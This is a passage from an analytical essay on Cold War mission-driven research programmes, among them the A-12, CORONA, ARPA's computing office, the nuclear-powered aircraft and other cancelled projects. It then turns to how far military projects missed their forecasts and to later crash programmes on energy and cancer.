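Most of the delay came from things nobody yet knew how to make. Air friction would heat the aircraft's skin to more than 500°F, too hot for aluminium, and steel was too heavy, so Johnson chose a titanium alloy. Lockheed rejected at least 80 per cent of the early deliveries, and the metal broke the company's tools. Some welded wing panels lasted indefinitely while others failed within weeks. The engineers eventually noticed that the bad panels dated from the summer, when the local waterworks added more chlorine, so they began washing the parts in distilled water.

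Putting the engineers next to the workshop probably helped them find the cause, but nobody could have found it before the panels failed. The aircraft also needed new lubricants, hydraulic fluid and fuel. Lockheed never found a sealant that stopped the fuel tanks from leaking.

In July 1961 Johnson wrote in his log that Lockheed was "having a horrible time building the first airplane". Bissell told him he hoped this was "the last of such disappointments short of a severe earthquake in Burbank", where the Skunk Works was based. The delays weakened the trust behind the hands-off arrangement, and the CIA then sent an aeronautical engineer to Lockheed to monitor the work.

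Robarge credits the rules carried over from the U-2 with much of the programme's eventual success. They may well have made a very hard project possible, and a more bureaucratic project could have taken even longer. But the team didn't repeat the U-2's eight-month schedule. The A-12 also never did the job it was built for. By 1962 American officials knew that a new Soviet radar could track it, and it flew its first mission in 1967, in East Asia. The CIA retired it the following year.

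### CORONA

Eisenhower approved CORONA in February 1958. The satellite would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft would catch by its parachute. Bissell ran the programme with the Air Force officer Osmund Ritland as his deputy, as he had on the U-2. The public knew the launches as Discoverer, supposedly a series of engineering and scientific flights.

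The first launch attempt, on 21 January 1959, began what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* calls a "string of failures". On the Discoverer flight of 13 April, the capsule separated at the wrong time and the recovery failed. The first satellite to carry a camera, launched on 25 June, never reached orbit. According to *Lockheed WS-117L*, a reference page on the satellites, later attempts failed because boosters exploded or because upper stages, cameras, film or re-entry equipment were faulty. ASPRS, the American society for aerial and satellite mapping, also reports that one satellite tumbled in orbit and one parachute tore.

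*CORONA*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, counts twelve failed missions. The thirteenth worked but carried no film. The fourteenth went up on 18 August 1960, and an aircraft caught its capsule in mid-air the next day. ASPRS calls this the ninth attempt, apparently because some of the earlier flights were only tests. The capsule held 3,000 feet of film covering 1.65 million square miles, more than all the U-2 flights had produced by then.

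CORONA made a lot of progress during its twelve failures in a row, but the results hid it because a mission returned nothing unless every step worked. Suppose a mission has five steps and each succeeds 60 per cent of the time. All five will succeed in about one mission in 13. If engineers raise each step to 80 per cent, about one mission in three will succeed. A sponsor who counts only the pictures will see a long run of failures, which can look like proof that the design is hopeless, and then a sudden improvement.

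The engineers could also see which step had failed and fix it before the next launch. Scherer argued that such learning favours running trials in sequence, and CORONA's managers did this with launches about every six weeks on average.

Eisenhower kept paying for CORONA chiefly because he needed the pictures and was running out of other ways to get them. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, he stopped the flights over Soviet territory. By then CORONA had been failing for more than a year. In July 1959, knowing that the satellite was in serious trouble, he had also given final approval for the A-12. The government was paying for two routes to the same photographs, much as Conant had wanted for the atomic bomb. The A-12 proved redundant, but nobody could have known that in 1959.

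Secrecy made it easier for Eisenhower to be patient with CORONA. In the same months, Congress was pressing the Air Force about its Atlas failures. Reporters could see that Discoverer rockets had failed, but they didn't know that Discoverer was the country's best hope of photographing Soviet missile sites, so Eisenhower faced less pressure to explain himself or cancel the programme. Secrecy protects bad projects equally well, though, and an outsider could not have known from CORONA's first twelve missions that the thirteenth would work.

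The managers also accepted a crude early system and improved it in service, as happened with Polaris. CORONA's early pictures showed objects no smaller than 35 to 40 feet across, while the U-2's designers had wanted to see things under 10 feet. CORONA reached six to ten feet only towards the end of the programme, which closed in 1972.

It is hard to say how much sooner the photographs came because of CORONA. The Soviet Union, which had its own urgent programme, first recovered reconnaissance film from orbit in 1962, so a less determined American effort might easily have taken a year or two longer. Little of that gain can be due to Bissell's small office, because CORONA depended on the Air Force's Thor missile as its booster, an upper stage from Lockheed, a camera from Itek and film from Eastman Kodak. The small office mainly helped by making decisions quickly and keeping the programme secret.

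### ARPA's computing office

Eisenhower's administration created ARPA in 1958, in response to Sputnik. In October 1962 the agency hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had written about people and computers thinking together, to run its research on military command and control. His part of the agency became the Information Processing Techniques Office. It had a director and a few assistants, and its early budget was on the order of $10 million a year, less than NASA was then spending every two days.

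At the time, most people used a computer by handing in a stack of punched cards and coming back later for the result. Licklider wanted them to work with the machine directly. He looked for groups that already had the talent to achieve this and gave them enough money to work for years, with few instructions. The largest early grant, about $2 million, went to MIT for Project MAC, which developed time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. MIT had shown a working time-sharing system the year before he arrived at ARPA. He also supported John McCarthy's work on artificial intelligence at Stanford, a group at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh, another at Berkeley, and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse.

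Licklider left in 1964, but his successors kept the same approach. One of them, Robert Taylor, had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different distant computer with its own commands. In 1966 he persuaded ARPA's director to pay for a network that would join such machines. Paul Baran at RAND and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had already separately developed the idea behind it, now called packet switching, which is to cut messages into small blocks and send each one through the network on its own.

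Lawrence Roberts, whom Taylor had recruited, planned the network, and ARPA hired Bolt Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm in Massachusetts, to build the small computers that would relay messages. A core team of about ten people delivered the first one in roughly eight months, at the end of August 1969. The first message travelled between two sites in California on 29 October, and the ARPANET connected four sites by the end of the year.

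This last stage looks a lot like the U-2 project because the concept was settled, the team was small, the customer was one office that could make decisions, and the contract had a firm delivery date. In the earlier research, Licklider's aim was broad, nobody expected results by a certain year, and the Soviets were not threatening to build a network first, so most of his office's work was not, strictly speaking, mission-driven funding.

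The office is therefore good evidence for giving small groups the freedom to choose what to build, and it suggests that they don't need a clear rival and a single goal. The Cold War still mattered, because without Sputnik there would have been no ARPA and the Pentagon would have had less reason to pay for computing. The rivalry kept the budget up, but it didn't determine what the researchers built.

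Davies proposed a national packet network for Britain in the mid-1960s, but the Post Office, which ran the telephones, didn't build it, and he had to settle for a small network inside his own laboratory. So good engineers had the idea without ARPA but couldn't get the money for a large trial. Since several people were already pursuing the idea, packet networks would probably have come a few years later without ARPA, rather than decades later.

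The computing office was ARPA's most admired. In the same years, the agency ran a large programme of counter-insurgency research for the war in Vietnam, which few people hold up as a model. Even within computing, the agency later took a more goal-driven approach with its Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s.

### The evidence on team size

Three famous cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans made the best-known attempt to find one in a large sample in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and asked whether later work built on each one as a new starting point or as an addition to earlier work.

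Their measure, the disruption index, sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the paper in question but none of the works in its reference list, and their number is *a*. Others cite both the paper and at least one of those works (*b*), or cite the earlier works and ignore the paper (*c*). The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that people who cite a paper tend not to cite the earlier work it built on. As teams grew from one person to 50, the average score fell by about 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Wu, Wang and Evans also followed individual researchers, who did less disruptive work when they joined larger teams.

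Critics have since challenged the index itself. Large teams tend to cite more references, and a longer list lowers the score almost automatically. In an invented example, 20 later papers cite a paper. Fifteen of them cite none of its references and five cite at least one, while 80 other papers cite only the references. The paper's score is (15 − 5)/100, or 0.1. If the same paper had a longer reference list, more of the 20 would happen to cite something on it. If ten did, and 160 other papers cited only the references, the score would drop to zero, though the discovery would be the same.

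*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) concludes that this effect accounts for the whole negative link between team size and disruption. When its researchers used their own measure, disruption rose with team size. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) also finds a slight rise after adjusting for publication date and the growth of reference lists, but teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 of a standard deviation, which the paper treats as noise. It adds that Wu, Wang and Evans made a tiny effect look large by reporting percentiles, because nearly all papers score very close to zero and a minute change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

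*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) defends the original result. It argues that the link holds after controlling for the length of the reference list, and that critics who count only five years of citations miss work by small teams that others cite only later. The two sides now disagree even about the direction of the effect, so no conclusion should depend heavily on it.

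The dispute has limited bearing on whether small teams bring technologies forward, because the index measures what kind of work a team did, not how soon the team did it. The number of authors on a paper is also a poor guide to the size of an engineering project. Even if the original finding is right, it hardly shows that small teams bring technologies forward, since Wu, Wang and Evans found that the influence of small teams' work tends to come later, if at all.

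### Where the ARPA model fits

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, ask which problems suit an agency like ARPA. In their account, the programme directors' authority matters more than the small staff. A director designs a programme, chooses projects without being bound by a vote of outside reviewers, and manages them actively, moving money away from those that disappoint. The agency can also hire quickly and for short terms.

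They think this works best for research that serves a mission, involves an early-stage technology, and is in a field where the ordinary system of innovation is doing badly. Technologies often improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. Early on, a modest sum can test several directions, and an expert may see promise that a committee would miss. The last condition matters because a public agency adds little if companies and investors are already finding and funding the good ideas.

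Computing in 1962 met all three conditions. The Pentagon had a use for it, interactive computing had barely begun, and most manufacturers were content to sell machines that processed stacks of punched cards. The U-2 doesn't fit so well, because jet engines and airframes were already well developed. Johnson's team was small because a few people could hold the whole design in their heads and order most of the parts from elsewhere.

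### Cause of speed, or a form that suited the problem

The U-2 and the Bell X-16 offer the closest thing to a fair comparison between a small team and ordinary procurement. Both were high-altitude spy planes with the same type of engine, and in 1955 both were under development, the U-2 by Lockheed's small team and the X-16 by Bell for the Air Force. Bell's prototype was due in the spring of 1956 at the earliest. The U-2 flew about eight months before that, and the Air Force then dropped the X-16, so nobody knows whether Bell would have been on time.

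Some of those eight months surely came from Johnson's methods and Bissell's freedom to spend. But the X-16 was a more demanding aircraft. Air Force engineers preferred it because it had two engines, proper wheels and an armoured, pressurised compartment for the pilot, and Johnson had left such things out. The two explanations are connected, because a small team with one customer can drop requirements more easily than a large organisation. But a larger team allowed to drop the same requirements might have saved much of the same time.

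The small team was therefore a real but modest cause of speed. It cut the time people spent waiting for each other, which can be a large part of a project like the U-2, where most of the knowledge and parts already exist. It helped much less with the A-12's titanium and engines, or with a satellite that had to fail repeatedly before its builders knew what was wrong. The sponsor's patience and the capacity of outside firms mattered more in those cases.

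Small teams' record also looks better because of the projects they were given, since nobody asked 25 engineers to enrich uranium or build the Saturn V. The CIA itself judged the method by the U-2, which was an easier project than its successor. In 1959 some CIA officials preferred Convair's design for that successor because it was harder to see on radar. Lockheed won largely because it had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget. It then delivered the new plane, the A-12, a year late and at more than twice the price.

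## Programmes with money and a rival that failed

The A-12 came late and cost too much, but it flew. Other programmes of those years had large budgets and the same Cold War rivalry, but never delivered what their sponsors wanted. The Soviet N1 rocket was one, and the United States had several. People who cite Apollo rarely mention these failures. The earliest was an American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber.

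### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A nuclear-powered aircraft could in principle stay in the air for days and reach any target in the world. In May 1946 the Air Force hired the Fairchild company to study the idea, according to the General Accounting Office's audit, *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear work, later joined as an equal partner. President Kennedy's administration ended the programme in March 1961, two months before his Moon speech. By then it had cost $1.04 billion, nearly half as much as the Manhattan Project before allowing for inflation, and nobody had built a prototype of the aircraft.

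The early forecasts were cautious. In 1948 a study group at MIT predicted that a nuclear aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the first years. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (1950), the government scientists working on the reactor saw "moderately good grounds" for expecting uranium-powered supersonic flight.

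A jet engine compresses air, heats it and lets it rush out of the back. In a nuclear jet, the heat comes from a reactor rather than from burning fuel. General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the air flows through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries the heat from the reactor to radiators inside the engine. The direct cycle was simpler, but it needed a large reactor to give the air enough hot surface to pass over. Liquid metal carries heat much better than air, so the reactor could be smaller, but in 1959 nobody had yet run a reactor with the coolant Pratt & Whitney planned to use.

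The size of the reactor mattered because a larger reactor needed a heavier shield, which the aircraft had to lift. A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays that would kill the crew without a thick layer of shielding. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shield has to be a metre thick all round. The shield for a spherical reactor with a radius of half a metre fills (4/3)π(1.5³ − 0.5³), or about 14 cubic metres. If the reactor's radius is one metre, the shield fills (4/3)π(2³ − 1³), or about 29 cubic metres, and is more than twice as heavy.

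Designers tried to save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and part around the crew. This left the rest of the aircraft exposed to strong radiation, so engineers had to find out how radiation affected tyres, oils and insulation. According to the CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, the Air Force made 47 flights between July 1955 and March 1957 to test shielding, using modified B-36 bombers that carried a small reactor but weren't powered by it.

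More money could pay for research on a hotter, more compact reactor, which would need less shielding, but it could not make radiation easier to stop. Such a reactor also needed fuel and structural materials that could survive the heat. In December 1956 the government cancelled plans for a supersonic nuclear-powered bomber because designers had reached the limits of the available materials. The aircraft would have been too heavy and could not have flown far enough at supersonic speed.

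Eight different objectives followed one another in nine years, by GAO's count:

| Period | Objective |
|---|---|
| April 1952 – May 1953 | Demonstrate nuclear flight |
| May 1953 – November 1954 | Applied research |
| November 1954 – December 1956 | A supersonic bomber |
| January – March 1957 | Experiments, with no plan to fly |
| April 1957 – February 1958 | Experiments, with a plan to fly |
| March – October 1958 | A subsonic aircraft of military use |
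| October 1958 – July 1959 | An aircraft that stays aloft and launches missiles |
| July 1959 – March 1961 | Research on better reactors |

In May 1953 the Pentagon struck out the programme's entire budget request for the following year. By then General Electric had made most of the main parts of a test reactor. Seven months later the Air Force told the Atomic Energy Commission that an intercontinental bomber had the highest priority, and that a nuclear-powered one might be ready by 1960.

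The expected dates receded almost as fast as the years passed, and sometimes faster.

| Forecast made | First nuclear flight | Aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1956, by programme officials and General Electric | about 1960 | first 30 by 1964 |
| April 1957, by the Air Force | late 1963 or 1964 | 1966–1969 |
| July 1959, by the Pentagon's research director | 1963 at the earliest | about 1970 at the earliest |

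The research director, the physicist Herbert York, thought the programme had wasted most of its money on "brute force and expensive approaches". Only a very small part of the $900 million spent by then had gone into developing a high-performance reactor. The rest had paid for whatever might get an aircraft into the air soonest, and that aircraft would "just barely fly".

York's opponents, who included the Air Force's chief of staff and General Electric, replied that aviation had always advanced by flying limited prototypes and improving them. This was a reasonable argument, and CORONA's managers succeeded in much the same way the following year. But York thought an aircraft built from existing materials would have little room for improvement. The 1956 cancellation supports him, because the obstacle then was materials, which engineers could test on the ground. In 1954 Oak Ridge had run a small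 reactor at the temperatures a jet engine needs, for about $4 million in total.

Haste also led the government to build facilities too early. GAO listed $17.1 million of facilities that the programme used little or not at all. An $8.1 million hangar and test building in Idaho was finished in July 1959, the month York called off preparations for flight. In Georgia, workers had started two bridges and a 5.9-mile road to a laboratory that the Air Force then cancelled. The missile programmes had saved about two years by building bases before the missiles worked, but building early saved nothing here because there was no engine to put in the buildings.

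Spending on the nuclear aircraft averaged about $70 million a year, the project received only half of the $2 billion that the MIT group had forecast, and its priority kept changing. A supporter of mission-driven funding could therefore argue that it was not a fair test. GAO's auditors agreed that such a complex project needed more stable goals, but an Air Force official replied that the goals had shifted because estimates of what engineers could achieve kept shifting. The instability was therefore partly a result of the technical trouble, as well as a cause of it.

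The physics made a nuclear aircraft very difficult to build, and better alternatives then removed the reason to keep trying. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told Congress in 1959 that a nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over one that burned ordinary fuel. The first Atlas missiles went into service that October.

### A false report of a Soviet rival

On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week ran an article headed "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". It claimed that the aircraft had been flying near Moscow for at least two months, as GlobalSecurity.org's *Soviet Atomic Bombers* recounts. Time's *Armed Forces Slow Bird* quoted an Aviation Week editorial complaining that the Soviets had beaten the Americans "needlessly", and reported that the Pentagon was sceptical. On 10 December President Eisenhower told reporters that there was no reliable evidence of any such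 flight, according to *Fakes that pay off* from Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums. Ingenium also notes that the reported aircraft looked very like the Myasishchev M-50, a real Soviet bomber with ordinary engines.

The magazine now calls the report the product of an elaborate hoax. Its retrospective, Aviation Week's *1958*, also credits the story with helping to extend American funding for a few more years. This may be right, but the story didn't lead to a crash programme. The Pentagon had refused to pay for test flights shortly before the article appeared, and it kept refusing afterwards. Sputnik hadn't changed the policy a year earlier either. A congressional subcommittee appealed to Eisenhower to speed up the nuclear aircraft, but in February 1958 he rejected an early flight. The same fear of Soviet technology had just released large sums for missiles, where advisers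 had a convincing plan for using the money.

According to the CIA history, Soviet intelligence learned of a B-36 flight in December 1955 and took it as a successful test of reactor shielding and a step towards a nuclear-powered aircraft. Each side's experiments encouraged the other to work on such an aircraft. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union flew a reactor in a modified bomber of its own, but gave up within a few years because long-range missiles had made the idea obsolete.

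### Dyna-Soar, the orbiting laboratory and the nuclear rocket

In October 1957, within days of Sputnik, the Air Force began Dyna-Soar, a small winged spaceplane that a rocket would put into orbit and a pilot would land on a runway. Over six years the Air Force changed the booster more than once and never settled whether the plane was for research, reconnaissance or bombing. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled it on 10 December 1963, after the Air Force had spent about $410 million and before the plane had flown. He could not see what it would do that NASA's Gemini capsule would not do sooner. Re-entry at orbital speed was a hard problem, but it was not why the project ended, and Boeing was already building the first vehicle. The Air Force did not fly a small winged orbital plane until 2010, when it launched the X-37B, which has no pilot.

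On the day he cancelled Dyna-Soar, McNamara announced the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. Its public purpose was to find out what military crews could do in space. In secret, the plan was for two astronauts at a time to spend about a month photographing the Soviet Union with a very powerful camera. President Johnson approved full development in August 1965. The expected cost then roughly doubled to about $3 billion, and the first crewed flight slipped into the early 1970s. The Nixon administration cancelled the laboratory in June 1969, after the government had spent about $1.5 billion and flown one test with a mock-up. The war in Vietnam was straining the budget, and uncrewed satellites descended from CORONA were taking steadily better pictures.

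The nuclear rocket came closest to success. Los Alamos began work on it in 1955, and NASA later became its sponsor, while the Atomic Energy Commission developed the reactors. The rocket pumps liquid hydrogen through a hot reactor. The gas leaves the nozzle roughly twice as fast as the exhaust of the best chemical engines, so a spacecraft needs much less propellant to do the same job. Engineers ran reactors at full power in the Nevada desert through the 1960s, including one for an hour without a break. In 1969 they started and stopped a complete test engine more than two dozen times.

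The nuclear rocket engine succeeded where the nuclear aircraft had failed, partly because a reactor is easier to use in a rocket. The reactor runs for minutes or hours instead of days, and a long spacecraft can keep its crew far from it, behind a shield on one side. But the engine's main purpose was to send people to Mars, and no president would pay for that. NASA ended the work in January 1973 after spending about $1.4 billion, and the engine has never flown.

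| Programme | Years | Approximate spending | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1.04bn | Weight and materials, then better alternatives |
| Dyna-Soar | 1957–1963 | $0.41bn | No settled use, and a simpler capsule |
| Manned Orbiting Laboratory | 1963–1969 | $1.5bn | Automatic satellites and a tight budget |
| Nuclear rocket | 1955–1973 | $1.4bn | No mission to Mars |

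Only the nuclear aircraft met a physical obstacle that its engineers could not overcome in time. The other three programmes might well have worked with more years and money, so they are weak evidence that the sponsors had chosen impossible problems. They are better evidence that a continuing rivalry does not guarantee continued support. The Soviet Union was still a rival in 1963, 1969 and 1973, but fear of it no longer sustained these projects once officials had found another way to meet the need or no longer saw a need.

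### How far military projects missed their forecasts

A handful of cancelled projects can't show how programmes usually turn out. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, the RAND economists Marshall and Meckling (1962) examined a wider sample of 22 major items of military equipment (nine fighters, three bombers, four cargo or tanker aircraft and six missiles). For each, they divided the latest estimate of the production cost per unit by the earliest they could find. The ratio averaged 6.5 before adjustment. Part of the increase came from inflation and from the services buying fewer units than planned, which raises the cost of each. Two analysts separately corrected for both factors and got averages of 3.2 and 2.4.

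These averages come largely from a few very bad cases. In both corrected sets the median is only about 1.5, so half of the weapons overran by no more than about 50 per cent. Marshall and Meckling also asked technical experts to sort the projects by how large an advance each one attempted:

| Technical advance | Number of weapons | Average cost ratio, first analyst | Average cost ratio, second analyst |
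|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Forecast and actual dates of first service were also available for ten of the weapons. All ten were late, by two years on average and by five at worst. Development took 1.5 times as long as planners had expected. None of the ten had received less money than originally planned, so a shortage of funds doesn't explain the delays. Performance came closer to the plan, because the services punished contractors more for a slow aircraft than for a late one. Most of the 22 weapons fell short in some respect, often in reliability, but usually only slightly.

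Marshall and Meckling admitted that their data were messy. Some of the earliest estimates were made well into a project, and some of the latest were still forecasts because the project had been cancelled or was unfinished. They thought the way they handled the data was more likely to understate the errors than to exaggerate them.

Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, used about fifty RAND case studies to explain why the forecasts were so poor. The finished weapon was seldom the one planners had costed. Of six then-recent fighters, four ended up with different engines, five needed extensive airframe changes, and three had a different role from the one the Air Force first intended.

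Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer, who had proposed the time-cost trade-off, studied twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial developments in detail for *The weapons acquisition process*. Williamson reports in a later study of defence costs that the weapons programmes with the longest delays also tended to have the largest budget overruns, with a correlation of 0.57. This is consistent with the trade-off because harder problems take both more time and more money, as with Lichtenberg's projects. High spending therefore doesn't show that a sponsor has made a programme faster.

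The record has not obviously improved since. *In the Fullness of Time* (2018), by Franck, Hildebrandt and colleagues, found that major American defence programmes overran their schedules by an average of more than 24 months in the two decades to 2017. The study used the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress and also counted the reasons programme managers gave for changing a date. Technical and testing problems accounted for 574 entries, administrative changes for 460 and funding for only 52. The administrative changes included restructured programmes and could hide some budget cuts. The study is unpublished, so the count is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with Marshall and Meckling's conclusion that money is seldom the stated reason for a delay.

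The F-35 fighter shows the risk of concurrency. Its managers accepted a tight schedule with a lot of overlap, partly because they expected computer simulation to replace some flight tests. The aircraft then grew too heavy and needed a larger engine, which forced a redesign of the fuselage. The first version entered service in 2015, 22 years after the project began (Franck, Hildebrandt and Udis, 2016, *Toward Realistic Acquisition Schedule Estimates*).

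These figures measure how far projects missed their forecasts, not how many failed. They also help estimate how much time successful programmes saved. The Navy approved Polaris in December 1956 for service in 1963. If that ordinary plan had slipped by Marshall and Meckling's average, the missile would have arrived in about 1966. In that case, the crash programme saved five or six years, rather than the two or three implied by the planned date. The larger estimate is uncertain because the average comes from only ten weapons, and the early plans for them may have been unusually rushed. Still, a planned date is usually an optimistic estimate of when a technology would have arrived without a crash programme.

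### Failure as the price of many bets

Defenders of mission-driven funding can reasonably reply that a sponsor who pays for parallel approaches expects most of them to fail. The fair test is the return on everything the sponsor paid for, not the result of a single project such as the nuclear aircraft. The four cancelled American programmes together cost about $4.4 billion, a sixth of what Apollo cost, and even they produced some useful research. The Atomic Energy Commission thought that the aircraft programme's work on shielding and high-temperature materials had been of great value to the space programme, though it couldn't put a figure on the benefit.

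On this view, cancelling a project early is good management. *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation* (Lofgren, 2018) reports that McNamara stopped a nuclear-powered ramjet, an engine for a low-flying missile, after $200 million had been spent. Edward Teller called the cancellation the biggest mistake since the country had failed to develop long-range ballistic missiles after the war. Ballistic missiles have since done the ramjet's job, so McNamara was probably right. But Teller's comparison had some basis, because the Air Force had cancelled Convair's missile in 1947 and lost years as a result.

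The defence works best for projects that were set up as bets, with a cheap early test and a date for deciding whether to go on. On Klein's argument, this matters because a sponsor that can learn most of what it needs in the first tenth of the spending can afford to start several projects and drop the poor ones, rather than paying for each in full before learning anything.

The ramjet and the nuclear rocket fit the description fairly well, since both went through reactor tests on the ground before anyone paid for a flight vehicle. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory could be seen as a bet that astronauts would do better than automatic cameras, but the government let it continue until spending reached the original estimate for the whole project. Dyna-Soar had no clear question to answer because its sponsors hadn't agreed on its purpose.

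The nuclear aircraft is the hardest programme to defend. It had two competing engines, but after eight years of work on both, the Atomic Energy Commission still felt unable to choose between them. Seven advisory committees reviewed the programme in a decade without settling its future. In 1959 the congressional committee on atomic energy called the spending of $150 million a year a "holding operation" to avoid difficult decisions. Its members wanted to speed up work on the aircraft, while York wanted to go back to working on the reactor, but both sides could see that nobody was deciding. If the Air Force did have a portfolio in 1947, it stopped funding the eventual winner to save money and continued to fund the nuclear aircraft.

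A government that wants strong armed forces can be content if missiles succeed and nuclear bombers fail. But success elsewhere in a portfolio doesn't help a sponsor who wants one particular technology by a certain date. That sponsor needs to know how likely a programme like its own is to succeed.

### What a true success rate would need

The four cancelled programmes, the ramjet, the Manhattan Project, Atlas, Polaris, Apollo, the U-2, the A-12 and CORONA make twelve American efforts, seven of which produced something that worked. This does not mean that such programmes succeed 58 per cent of the time, because these twelve are well known as a result of historians finding them interesting. A project cancelled with little notice after two years and $30 million is unlikely to be among them.

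To find the true success rate, researchers would need to choose programmes by their starting conditions, before looking at the results. They could go through budget papers and presidential directives from 1945 to 1975 and include every project with a stated technical goal, a target date, a budget above a fixed threshold and a rival named by its sponsors. They would record the forecasts made at the time, then check whether each project met its goal and how late it was. If a project's goal changed, they would still judge it by the original one. The nuclear aircraft, for example, would enter the list in 1955 as a supersonic bomber due in 1963, so a subsonic test aircraft in 1965 would not have counted as a success.

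Leaving out programmes that lost their priority or funding, on the grounds that they no longer met the conditions, would bias the result. Sponsors tend to withdraw support from projects that are going badly, so this would remove most of the failures. Secrecy is a harder problem, because researchers cannot count a programme that they don't know existed. The US government kept most of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory's records classified until 2015.

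## The same model applied to energy, cancer and vaccines

Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project the United States could win, and they picked one they thought engineers could finish. The American government has also tried mission-driven funding on energy, cancer and COVID-19. It chose these problems because they were killing people or damaging the economy, and hoped that money and organisation would supply whatever was missing. The worse these programmes did compared with Apollo, the more of Apollo's success is explained by the choice of a feasible project.

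### Energy research after 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and fuel prices rose quickly. Congress reorganised federal energy research twice in the next four years, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". Stine's comparison for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sets the energy budget beside those of the two famous programmes, in 2008 dollars:

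| Programme | Total | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22bn | $4bn | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98bn | $7bn | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40bn | $7bn | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118bn | $3bn | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the late 1970s the government spent as much on energy research each year as it had on Apollo in an average year, and over 35 years it spent more in total. But Apollo's average includes years of low spending at the start and end, so its peak was much higher. Energy research also never took more than a quarter of the share of national income that the other two programmes did. A supporter of crash programmes could therefore argue that the country never really tried one for energy.

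Stine's explanation depends less on money. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal, and anyone could tell whether it had been met. Energy research had at least three goals, which sometimes conflicted: a wider range of fuels, commercially viable technologies, and less harm to the environment. Burning more coal, for example, would reduce oil imports but make the air dirtier.

The other difference was that the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so it could accept almost any price. With energy, the government pays for the research, but households and firms decide whether to buy the result, and they compare it with what they already use.

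The Synthetic Fuels Corporation shows how much price competition matters. Congress created it in 1980 to support large plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and shale, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Germany had run its air force on fuel from coal during the Second World War, so the chemistry was as well understood as the physics of the Moon landing had been. But synthetic fuel, unlike the Moon rocket, had to compete with a cheaper alternative. Oil fell from about $35 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 in 1986, and the government closed the corporation that year. The Congressional Research Service also blames environmental problems, poor administration and President Reagan's lack of support.

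Members of Congress have since proposed a "New Manhattan Project" for energy. A 2009 bill of that name listed seven goals, four of which set a limit on cost. One required biofuel to cost no more than 105 per cent of the price of petrol for the same amount of energy. The House voted the plan down by 256 to 172.

Stine's comparison of what the government spent and what it wanted helps explain why the energy programmes disappointed people, but she doesn't estimate whether the research made any energy technology arrive sooner. Her comparison also suggests that a technology sold in a market is ready only when engineers know how to make it and buyers are willing to pay what it costs.

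### The War on Cancer

The campaign that led to the National Cancer Act of 1971 openly copied Apollo. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces it to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. In 1968 she read a book by the physician Solomon Garb, who wanted the government to make a cure for cancer a national goal, as it had with putting a man into orbit. Garb thought the space programme had shown that money could buy scientific talent.

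In December 1969 a committee close to Lasker bought a full page in the New York Times to tell President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of drug treatment for childhood leukaemia: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." He thought the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. The committee proposed conquering the disease by the nation's bicentennial in 1976. The following summer both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution with the same target date.

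In his State of the Union address in January 1971, Nixon called for the kind of effort against cancer that "split the atom and took man to the moon". By May he was more careful. In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) again credited good management for the bomb and the Moon landing, but passed on experts' warning that medical research was "a notoriously unpredictable enterprise". He signed the National Cancer Act that December. By 1977 the government was spending four times as much on cancer research as before.

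Many scientists thought the comparison was wrong. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer institute, said the plan was like "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to an article excerpted by the history website Bunk. Craig Thompson made the same point decades later as head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital.

Cancer is nearly a hundred diseases, which start in different tissues and respond to different treatments. In 1971 nobody knew what made a normal cell begin to multiply out of control. Rettig reports that many researchers had avoided the subject because it looked too complex, and says that scientists prefer problems they have some chance of solving. But Congress chose cancer because people feared it more than any other disease.

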